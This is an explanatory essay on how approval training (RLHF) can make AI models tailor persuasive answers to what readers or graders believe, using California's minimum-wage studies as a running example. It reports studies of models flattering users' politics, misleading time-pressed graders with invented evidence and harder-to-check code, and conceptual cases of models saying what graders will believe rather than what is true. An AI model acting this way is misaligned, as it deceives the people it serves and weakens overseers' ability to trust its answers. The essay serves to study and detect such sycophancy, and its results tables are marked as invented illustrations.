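# Judging whether an AI model's persuasive answer is true when you cannot check the facts

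## An answer its reader cannot check

AI language models answer questions about medicine, law, economics and many other subjects, often for readers with far less knowledge of the subject than the model has. These readers can usually tell whether an answer is clear and well argued. It is harder for them to tell whether it is true, because a false answer can be just as clear and well argued. AI safety researchers treat this as part of the problem of scalable oversight, their name for methods meant to let people correctly judge the work of systems that exceed them in knowledge or ability.

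Suppose a restaurant owner and a union organiser ask the same model whether a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate many jobs. The owner expects heavy losses, the organiser expects none, and both let their opinion show in the question. The owner gets several smooth paragraphs built around *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that the state's increase from $16 to $20 an hour had reduced fast-food employment by about 3.5 percent after two years. The organiser gets equally smooth paragraphs built around *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026), which studies the same law with the same two government datasets and reports estimates ranging from a small loss to a small gain.

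The two readers are invented, but the studies are real, and every line of each answer could be accurate. Neither reader can see how the model got from the evidence to its answer. After weighing both studies, it may have favored one and said so, or it may have reached some other conclusion and written up whichever study suited the person asking. The second case would be tailoring, which researchers usually call sycophancy, and it could produce the same text as the first.

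People write one-sided accounts of this law without AI too. A press release from the Governor of California (2026) based its claim of no job loss on a single Berkeley study. Fortune (2026) reported the same Berkeley findings alongside a contrary estimate of 18,000 lost jobs, so its readers learned that there was a dispute, which the restaurant owner and the organiser might not.

### The question with a true answer

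Arguments about the minimum wage usually mix the question of whether it should rise with the question of how a rise would affect jobs. Only the second is a question of fact. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which polls prominent economists, once asked about the two separately for a federal minimum of $9. The panel split almost evenly on whether the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 34 percent agreeing and 32 percent disagreeing, but leaned towards calling it a desirable policy, with 47 percent agreeing and 11 percent disagreeing. Austan Goolsbee commented that whether the policy was desirable "Depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how much weight one gives to different people's gains and losses.

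The two are not perfectly separate, and the factual question must be made more precise before it can be answered. When the Kent A. Clark Center later asked whether a $15 minimum wage would lower employment in many states, Abhijit Banerjee replied by asking whether doubled wages and a 1 percent fall in employment would count as a yes, and over what period. "Many jobs" is also imprecise. The first version of the California study, *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025), estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3 percent. A model could give the owner the first figure and the organiser the second without telling either anything false.

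### What puts the facts out of reach

Sometimes there is no ground truth to consult, meaning no correct answer established independently of the model and the reader's own opinion. Economists are the people one would normally ask about the effects of a minimum wage, but they were divided in a 2015 poll on a $15 federal minimum. According to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, 26 percent expected substantially lower employment among low-wage workers and 24 percent disagreed. Chicago Booth's *What economists think about a $15 minimum wage* reported that nearly 40 percent were uncertain. In the Clark Center's later poll, Eric Maskin doubted that the data needed to answer the question existed.

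Sometimes the evidence exists but the reader lacks the training to use it. Dube measured job losses as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages. A conventional before-and-after comparison of California with other areas gave −0.19. Reweighting those areas so that their history before the law matched California's gave −0.04. The law raised fast-food wages by about 7 percent, so the first estimate implies a loss of about 1.3 percent of jobs and the second a loss of about 0.3 percent. A reader who doesn't know either method has no basis for preferring one estimate.

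Shortage of time can do the same to a perfectly capable reader. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, created the shortage on purpose: they gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, four of the five participants got about 49 percent right. (The fifth somehow reached 89 percent, and the researchers left that person out of the results, since the experiment needed people who could not manage without the model.)

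Another difficulty remains however much time or training the reader has. The number of jobs lost because of a law is the difference between employment with the law and employment without it, and only one of these can be observed. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* describes the 18,000 jobs as ones that California could have retained without the law. Future counts of the state's fast-food workers won't show how many there would have been if the law had not passed, so economists will still have to estimate that number from comparison groups they disagree about.

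### The contrast with a formal proof

A computer-checked proof is close to the opposite case. The prover writes every step in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An invalid step fails the check, however clever or dishonest the prover is. A reader can therefore safely accept a result from a much stronger prover, as long as they can trust the checking program and have made sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

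Oversight researchers tend to set mathematics aside for this reason. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. They were fairly confident that their method would work for formal mathematics, and tested it instead on physics puzzles that call for looser reasoning.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, warned against extending this arrangement to ordinary questions by relying on a person alone to check the model's argument, because the person's reasoning would replace the checking program and would have to be nearly infallible. In the minimum-wage case, a computer could rerun Dube's analysis and confirm that it gives −0.04, but it could not confirm that a weighted mixture of other places is a fair stand-in for California without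 the law. Most of the disagreement is about assumptions like this.

### Two judges

In this field, the "judge" is whoever must decide whether an answer is true. Any answer has at least two judges. One is the reader who will act on it, and the other did their work earlier, while the model was being trained.

AI companies shape their models partly through approval training, of which the standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human graders rate answers, a second model often learns to imitate their ratings, and training then adjusts the main model to produce answers that score well. A grader may be no better able than the restaurant owner to check an answer about the minimum wage. Suppose the grader prefers a confident answer that rests on one study to a hesitant one that lays out the dispute, because the confident one matches what they already thought. Training then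 moves the model slightly towards answers of that kind, on this question and on others like it. Months later, the owner receives the result. The grader's error can reach everyone who asks, so it can do more damage than the one bad decision the owner makes if fooled.

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, imagines a conservative grader who has no strong view on the minimum wage but still scores answers using a general intuition that government should stay small. Depending on who did the scoring, developers could end up with some agents that "think like republicans" and some that "think like democrats". This conjecture about training is plausible.

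### How researchers came to state the problem

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) start from the limits of human judges, who have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and cannot do all the thinking that some questions require. A system trained on human ratings might have no standard for truth other than what people rate highly. It may therefore give plausible but wrong answers without any intent to deceive.

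Irving and Askell also noticed that developers can tell whether a remedy worked only if they have another source of truth, in which case they could train on that source directly and wouldn't need the remedy. To get around this, they suggested experimenting on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. Bowman and colleagues did this in 2022, using an answer key that their participants never saw. The design is sensible, but applying a successful result to the minimum wage still requires extrapolation.

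Barnes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers to physics questions look to a layperson, and so has a reason to be lazy and wrong. They expected a reward based on human ratings to fail in the same way for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the physicist's character. An honest physicist might resist the incentive, but the fee does nothing to encourage that.

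In a talk from about 2023, Bowman narrowed the aim to truthfulness and asked how people can accurately supervise language models in domains that people do not fully understand. Bowman was willing to leave many questions unresolved as long as the answers that did emerge were reliable. By that standard, "the evidence does not settle it" is a good result for the minimum wage, though both readers would find it unsatisfying.

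In Clymer's minimum wage example, AI agents might gather superhuman knowledge of the subject and then feed politicians "tasty slop that aligns with the prevailing ideology". Irving and Askell had described a system that may never have learned to separate truth from approval. Clymer's agents know the truth and withhold it, which is worse in one way but more hopeful in another, because there is knowledge to extract. Clymer thinks suitable training could prevent this outcome. His agents study whether the minimum wage "should be abolished", which is partly a question of values. The example would work better with a question about the minimum wage's effect on jobs, because it is clearer what the agents would know.

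How far the problem had already arrived was a matter of opinion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argued that overseeing a smarter system is difficult because there is no way to obtain ground truth, but judged that people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing it directly. That judgement concerned the models' own conduct. It did not cover questions such as the effects of a wage law, for which ground truth was missing long before anyone asked a model.

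### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have studied an older form of this problem, which concerns human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman considers a novice who faces two experts who disagree, and who lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert too. Five kinds of evidence might still help the novice: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

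Arguments help a novice less than one would hope, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot verify them. The novice can still watch two experts debate, and if one always has a rebuttal and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that quickness and polish can mislead, because well-coached witnesses have them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can write fluently in support of almost anything, and the restaurant owner has no second expert to watch.

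Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent, as Goldman shows with probabilities. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds and learns that this expert believes the claim should become 80 percent confident in it. If a second, equally reliable and fully independent expert agrees, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second expert's agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and the novice should stay at 80 percent. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle does not hold in general.

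The minimum-wage sources show why it matters whether sources are independent. Fortune attributed the figure of 18,000 lost jobs to the Cato Institute, but the Cato brief summarises the Clemens study, so an answer that cites both Cato and Clemens makes one piece of evidence look like two. On the other side of the debate, Dube has co-authored work with Michael Reich, who worked on the Berkeley study. That link is much weaker than copying, and a novice would struggle to judge how much to discount the evidence because of it.

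Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. Evidence of an expert's interests is easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Training a model on people's approval gives it something like an interest in pleasing them. Consulting a rival model may not help much if its makers trained it the same way. Goldman similarly argues that a bias shared by a whole field of human experts is very hard for a novice to detect.

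Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to assess a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people could confirm it now, but on that day everyone in the city will be able to check by looking up. Nobody will ever be able to observe a California that never passed its wage law, so any track record that bears on the minimum-wage answer has to come from other questions.

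Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria pick out reliable experts but denies that novices can apply them independently. For instance, to decide whether economists agree for good reasons or out of herd instinct, one must know how much economists ought to defer to one another, which is itself expert knowledge. Levy argues that in practice people use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources. The owner and the organiser could then each work through Goldman's list in good faith and end with the views they started with. The objection is weakest against track records, at least when the outcome is as plain as an eclipse, which people can see whether or not they trusted the astronomer who predicted it.

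## Why training on approval favours answers that fit the reader

To train a model on approval, a developer needs a score for each answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores that are easy to confuse. The first is correctness, which costs too much to use at scale because establishing it usually takes several experts and plenty of time. The second is the rating that one person gives in a few minutes. The third, which most approval training maximises, comes from a reward model, a model that imitates human ratings. The reward model tends to copy the mistakes people make when they rate answers.

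A grader who cannot check whether an answer about the minimum wage is true has to score it on how credible it seems, so its truth cannot directly affect the score. How credible it seems depends partly on how well it reads and partly on what the grader already believed. Training therefore favours answers that agree with the grader, even if the model does not represent the fact that someone is grading it.

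This explains why answers drift towards the graders' opinions, but not why the restaurant owner and the union organiser would get different answers. A model can learn to treat them differently only if their questions hint at what the grader believes. This happens on ChatbotArena, a public site where users submit their own questions, compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Because the person asking is also the grader, a phrase like "won't this kill jobs?" helps predict which answer will win. A model that uses the hint will outscore one that gives everybody the same answer. When hired graders rate answers to other people's questions, the wording reveals less about the grader's beliefs, so answers will probably drift more towards opinions the graders share.

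Users seem to reward agreement. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

### Yes-men and newspapers

Workers can face the same incentive. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that they have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. In *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson explains the model with a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and wants to reward an employee for working to improve it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has a reason to work out what the boss believes instead of what the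 number is.

In Prendergast's result, the same incentive produces both effort and conformity, so a firm may do better to give up performance pay and accept less effort in order to keep its workers honest. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes this, showing that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report the findings truthfully. Conformity therefore results from particular ways of paying people, and in principle a developer might find a better way of rewarding a model. But the theorem concerns one worker with a carefully written contract, and it may not carry over to a reward model built from thousands of hurried ratings.

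Hanson objected instead that real bosses with yes-men tend to advertise their own estimates, whereas in Prendergast's model a boss who wants honest work should hide theirs until the last moment. Hanson suspects that these bosses are themselves judged by whether their subordinates agree with them. Hiding the estimate is only a partial remedy in approval training. An individual grader can keep quiet, but a large set of ratings still reveals what graders tend to believe, and the owner's question reveals the owner's view.

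Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, found an incentive in news markets similar to the one a single boss creates for Prendergast's worker, even when readers want only the truth. Readers do not know how good a newspaper's information is. A badly informed newspaper contradicts the truth more often than a well informed one, so readers who are fairly sure of the truth should expect bad newspapers to contradict them more often. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sensible reader concludes that it probably has poor information or poor judgement. A newspaper that cares about its reputation will therefore hesitate to print the story even if it believes the story is true.

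The reader in this model reasons correctly. Gentzkow and Shapiro point to a survey in which nearly 30 percent of conservatives but fewer than 15 percent of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, with the opposite pattern for National Public Radio. Perfectly rational readers with different starting beliefs would also produce such figures, which people often take as evidence of prejudice. If that is right, choosing fair-minded graders will not remove the incentive to agree with them.

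### How much agreement is worth

A simplified minimum-wage example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a grader is 70 percent sure that a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate many jobs. The grader thinks the model is equally likely to be an expert, which is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, which gives each answer half the time. The grader doesn't suspect the model of tailoring its answers. The model's score is the probability the grader assigns to its being an expert after reading its answer.

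The grader expects an expert to answer "jobs lost" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a guesser to do so with probability 0.5. That answer therefore raises the grader's belief that the model is an expert from 50 percent to 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.5), or 56.9 percent. The grader expects an expert to answer "no loss" with probability 0.34, so that answer lowers the belief to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.5), or 40.5 percent.

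Suppose the model is an expert and its evidence points to "no loss". If it started from the same 70 percent expectation as the grader, it should now put the probability of "no loss" at (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79.4 percent. Yet answering "no loss" still lowers its reputation by 16.4 points.

This could reverse if the truth comes out later. A grader who learns that the answer was right will put the chance of expertise at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64.3 percent. One who learns that it was wrong will put it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 16.7 percent. The honest answer has a 79.4 percent chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.794 × 64.3 + 0.206 × 16.7 = 54.5. The tailored answer has a 20.6 percent chance of being right, so its expected score is 26.5.

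| Answer given | Score if the truth never emerges | Expected score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Jobs lost" (tailored) | 56.9 | 26.5 |
| "No loss" (honest) | 40.5 | 54.5 |

Tailoring gains 16.4 points when the truth stays hidden and loses 28.0 when it emerges. It therefore gains points on average if the truth emerges on fewer than about 37 percent of questions, since the gains and losses balance at 16.4 / (16.4 + 28.0).

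The figure depends on the assumptions. With a grader who is 90 percent sure of job losses and everything else unchanged, the truth would have to emerge on about 56 percent of questions. With the original grader and a model that started with no expectation either way, 30 percent would be enough. For questions about the effects of a wage law, the real share is close to zero, which is too low under any of these assumptions.

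A grader who knew that answers were tailored to please would give less credit to one that fit their views. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model are wary in this way, which reduces the slant but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure of one side, and an ordinary newspaper's information is right 80 percent of the time. A perfectly informed paper would report the expected side 70 percent of the time, but the ordinary paper's information supports that side only 62 percent of the time. If readers never learn the truth, the ordinary paper protects its reputation by also reporting the expected side 70 percent of the time, which requires misreporting about 21 percent of the findings that go against the reader. Everyone can end up worse off than if the paper had been forced to be honest.

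In this model, the slant disappears if readers are likely enough to learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in discussions of tax policy, where results come late and are hard to observe. The employment effects of a wage law surely belong in the same category as tax policy.

### Whether competition helps

Rival newspapers can provide part of the missing check by exposing each other's errors. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election treated the two candidates more evenly in more competitive markets. But a rival can expose an error only if it knows the truth and readers believe it. In their model, rivals that comment on a story learn the truth with certainty, which no rival can do for a question about the minimum wage.

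*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about AI. In its model, a person chooses between two chatbots, one that knows the answer and one that is bluffing. Each chatbot's only goal is to be chosen. The person has a rough idea of the truth, enough to rule out some answers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing. In the equilibrium that is best for the person, the informed chatbot tells the truth.

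This result requires the person to have a peculiar habit of leaning towards the answer that seemed less likely beforehand when both look possible. If they pick at random instead, safe answers again become the bluffer's best choice, and the truthful arrangement no longer holds. Even with the habit, the person chooses the bluffer a third of the time if their own information can be off by as much as half the range of possible answers. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which neither chatbot conveys anything.

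Actual graders appear to do the opposite. Hörner and Onuchic cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data reward answers matching the user's beliefs. Hörner and Onuchic also cite an experiment by Thaler in which an incentive to seem truthful led people to tailor false reports to their audience's politics. The model is best read as showing that comparison could support honesty if graders behaved in a way they mostly don't.

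### Two rules that fit the same labels

Graders are often right, but even many correct ratings may not teach a model to be honest everywhere. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but a plan might tamper with the camera. The developers therefore add a "reporter" to the system, which answers questions about what is really going on, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label confidently.

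This training could produce two different reporters. The "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers are identical on simple cases and differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people. In those cases, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

The same argument applies directly to approval training. Suppose graders label as correct whatever they believe, and compare the rule "say what is true" with the rule "say what the grader will believe". Both rules produce the approved answer when the grader is right, but only the second does when the grader is wrong. The labels therefore never favour the first rule. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because every mistaken label favours the second rule.

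Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) discusses some proposed solutions. In one, people who know the truth label cases that would fool an ordinary grader, so that the human simulator gets those cases wrong and training moves the model away from it. This helps because the labels include facts the ordinary grader doesn't know. But Christiano and colleagues worry that the model could learn to predict what these better-informed labellers know, and would still go wrong on anything that fools them too.

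Another proposal relies on simplicity. Training may favour simpler rules, and reporting a conclusion the model has already reached looks simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues answer that translating the model's conclusions into human terms could be harder than simulating a person if the model thinks in very different terms from ours, for instance by tracking individual atoms instead of diamonds. This objection seems weaker for the minimum wage, since a model that learned economics from human writing probably represents employment in fairly human terms. But simplicity can only decide between rules that score equally well in training, and when graders make mistakes, simulating the grader scores better than reporting the model's own conclusion.

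The labels cannot rule out the second rule, but this does not prove that training will find it. Which rule the model learns depends on whatever else shapes it.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues looked for the effect in an actual training run. They used tasks for which they had the correct answers, but hid those answers from the graders. In one task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a grader with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, which graders had ten minutes to test. The researchers hired 35 people for the stories and 10 students with programming experience for the code, and paid them more for correct judgements.

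The models were small and dated from 2023. For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a general reward model based on ChatbotArena choices, and another with a reward model based on ratings of arguments about such stories. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that graders mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. The table also gives the share of wrong answers that graders approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

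| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The graders were as diligent as before, but the wrong answers had become harder to catch. The graders used their full three minutes on the stories, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The untrained model sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, whereas the trained model was consistent and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the graders' own tests.

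*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on this experiment, which many people took as a demonstration that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had set out to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time. During training, the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, which left too little information to answer some 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not have identified the right answer.

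Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that could handle the length. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to depend on more than the missing text. They didn't rerun the human grading or the other story condition. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

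Wen's team replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that widely used training software often cuts off text, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stood by their claim but accepted that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

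The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. A developer who wants correct answers would let the model read the question's source, so the 24-point rises on the story task are weak evidence about what would happen in that case. The flawed version still illustrates the mechanism fairly well. Because the model could not read the story, training could raise approval only by making its answers more persuasive. Once the model could read the story, accuracy improved. A question about the minimum wage is closer to the version without the story, except that the model may have read the evidence and the grader still cannot tell what it shows. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general incentive, and say that it has already led models to mislead users of real products whose makers trained on user feedback.

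### What better grading can reach

Developers can weaken the incentive without giving up approval training. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* proposes grading a model on how it handles evidence, including whether it changes its conclusions appropriately and identifies the important uncertainties. Clymer would use questions on which graders have no opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. In the worked example, if the grader's 70 percent becomes 50, an expert and a guesser are equally likely to give either answer, so agreeing with the grader brings no reward. Clymer would then test the models by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether they could forecast events or rediscover key findings.

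The difficulty is generalising from student loans to the minimum wage. Clymer concedes that a model whose goal had become human approval would look like a truth-seeking model during training, but would behave less like one as the answers people approve of diverged from the true ones. Good grading on neutral questions would reward both kinds of model equally.

A developer can also use written principles, such as requiring answers to present the main evidence on both sides, and have people or another model grade answers against them. This would catch the answers that the owner and the organiser received, since each leaves out the study that the other relies on. It would not catch an answer that describes both studies but gives the weaker one more weight. To notice that, the grader has to decide which study is weaker, and would again be judging by what seems credible.

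Automatic rewards, such as a proof checker or a full set of program tests, are the most effective remedy because the score doesn't depend on what the grader believes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval, accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled graders far less often. In an answer about the minimum wage, automatic checks can cover only the quotations and calculations.

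Checking many other questions makes up for this less easily than the 37 percent figure might suggest, because that calculation assumes the model cannot tell which answers someone will later verify. A model can easily distinguish algebra from labour economics, so the rate of checking on wage questions stays near zero even if a developer verifies every equation. Honesty learned on algebra may still carry over, because one habit for both subjects is simpler to learn than a separate habit for each, but approval ratings on the wage questions will keep working against it.

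## First check: does the answer change with who asks?

Tailoring depends on hints about what the reader thinks, so readers can test for it without knowing any economics. They can ask the same question again, change only who seems to be asking, and see whether the answer changes.

The restaurant owner could ask the model the same question three times, as an opponent of the rise, as a supporter, and with no stated view, changing only the sentence about who is asking. Numbers are easier to compare than essays, so a good question would be "By what percentage did California's $20 minimum wage change the number of fast-food jobs?" Each time, the owner should also ask how confident the model is that the law eliminated more than 1 percent of those jobs, and which studies it relied on.

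Each version needs a fresh session with the memory feature switched off, because one remembered sentence can affect the answer. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 US midterm elections, giving every model the same ten articles as search results for each question. Adding a remembered note that the user likes to read a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited.

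The owner also needs to repeat each version several times, since a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same. Hagar ran every combination ten times and included a note saying that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, which should make no difference. This note had no detectable effect, so the other notes mattered because of what they said.

Here is what the owner might find after five runs of each version. The results are invented.

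| Asker (invented results) | Estimated change in jobs, % | Average, % | Confidence in a loss above 1% | Study cited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of the rise | −2.7, −2.9, −3.0, −3.1, −3.3 | −3.0 | 85% | Clemens, 5 of 5 |
| No stated view | −0.9, −1.2, −1.5, −1.8, −2.1 | −1.5 | 60% | Clemens 3, Dube 2 |
| Supporter of the rise | 0.0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.6 | −0.3 | 20% | Dube, 5 of 5 |

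The estimates vary within each row, but the smallest loss reported to the opponent is still larger than the largest reported to the supporter. Ten estimates can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only one of those puts the five largest losses with the opponent. If the asker made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, or 0.4 percent. With a single run of each version, the opponent would get the larger loss half the time by chance.

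The opponent, the supporter or both have the wrong number, but you can't tell which from this test.

### Differences that are fine

A good human adviser also gives different answers to different people. The owner may want to know how the law affects payroll, the organiser how it affects members' hours, and an economist may prefer an elasticity. The advice can also properly depend on each person's values. A model could tell both the owner and the organiser that the law probably eliminated 1.5 percent of jobs, then help each of them weigh that loss against higher pay for everyone who kept their job. But the estimate, the confidence in it and the judgement of which studies are strongest should stay the same.

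Framing can change a good deal without any loss of accuracy. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a model wrote encyclopedia entries under left-leaning, neutral and conservative editorial personas. Its three entries on the Malay people differed in framing but were equally precise about facts. This is only partly reassuring, because the answers that the owner and the organiser received at the start could also have been accurate in every line. Even when two answers don't contradict each other, it is worth checking what each one leaves out.

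Sources are a borderline case. If a reader likes a particular newspaper, there is little harm in citing it first. But Hagar also tried a note that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. One of the ten search results for each question contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 5.5 cited that article in 54 percent of its answers with the note, up from 24 percent without it. The OpenAI models never cited it at all, and the average increase across the six models was 6.3 points. (An answer can cite an article in order to reject it, so this measures exposure more than endorsement.)

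A model can keep the benefits of adapting its answers to the user, without most of the risk, by adapting them later. In Fortune (2025), Cen, who worked on a study of chatbots' answers about elections, suggested that a model could start with a fairly generic answer and adapt it as the conversation continues. The owner would then at least see the common version first.

### How much the answers move

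*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the political stance of each answer on a five-point scale. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three were closed.

One condition used each side's vocabulary to ask the same question, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The average difference in stance was 0.74 points. In another condition, the question included a loaded premise, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow, and the difference was 1.14 points. Changing only the vocabulary reversed the model's side in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones.

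Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent. The owner can't assume that a good result for one company's model applies to another's.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user. The user's stated ideology affected the answers much more than race, gender, age or education did. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, reported a similar result from a test that compared 21 models' answers to a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user they knew nothing about. Every model's answers shifted to some degree.

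These experiments mostly measure opinions about policy. A model's answers can become more sympathetic to a border restriction without any factual claim changing, and a fair-minded person might also respond to the considerations that the loaded premises introduced. The vocabulary result is harder to excuse, although the two terms differ slightly in meaning. The results are a good reason to run the test on the minimum wage question, but we can't use them to predict how much an estimate of job losses would change.

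*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring factual answers. The researchers had one AI model play five political characters, from the far left to the far right, who argued with ChatGPT (running the older GPT-4o) and with Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters expressed views but never named their ideology. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the same factual questions in the same words.

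One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT said no outright in over 85 percent of its answers to centrist and liberal characters, but in only about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to the most conservative one. The other answers tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. On whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost everyone, and its explanation of global warming did not vary with ideology either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where there is room to hedge. If so, answers about the minimum wage are likely to change with who asks, since a model can hedge in either direction without saying anything an economist would call absurd.

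The recommended news sources differed much more. Grok made 81 percent of its recommendations of outlets rated as left-wing to the two liberal characters, and 95 percent of its recommendations of outlets rated as right-wing to the two conservative ones. A reader who checks an answer against the suggested sources could therefore be relying on outlets with the same slant.

In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's original view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the characters stated their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. The characters were also trying to persuade the chatbots, so some of the movement may have been a response to their arguments.

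### Opinion and identity

A user who writes "As an opponent of the rise" states an opinion, while one who writes "I own three restaurants" states only an identity, from which a model might guess the opinion. The two are worth testing separately because *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the models most affected by one were often among the least affected by the other.

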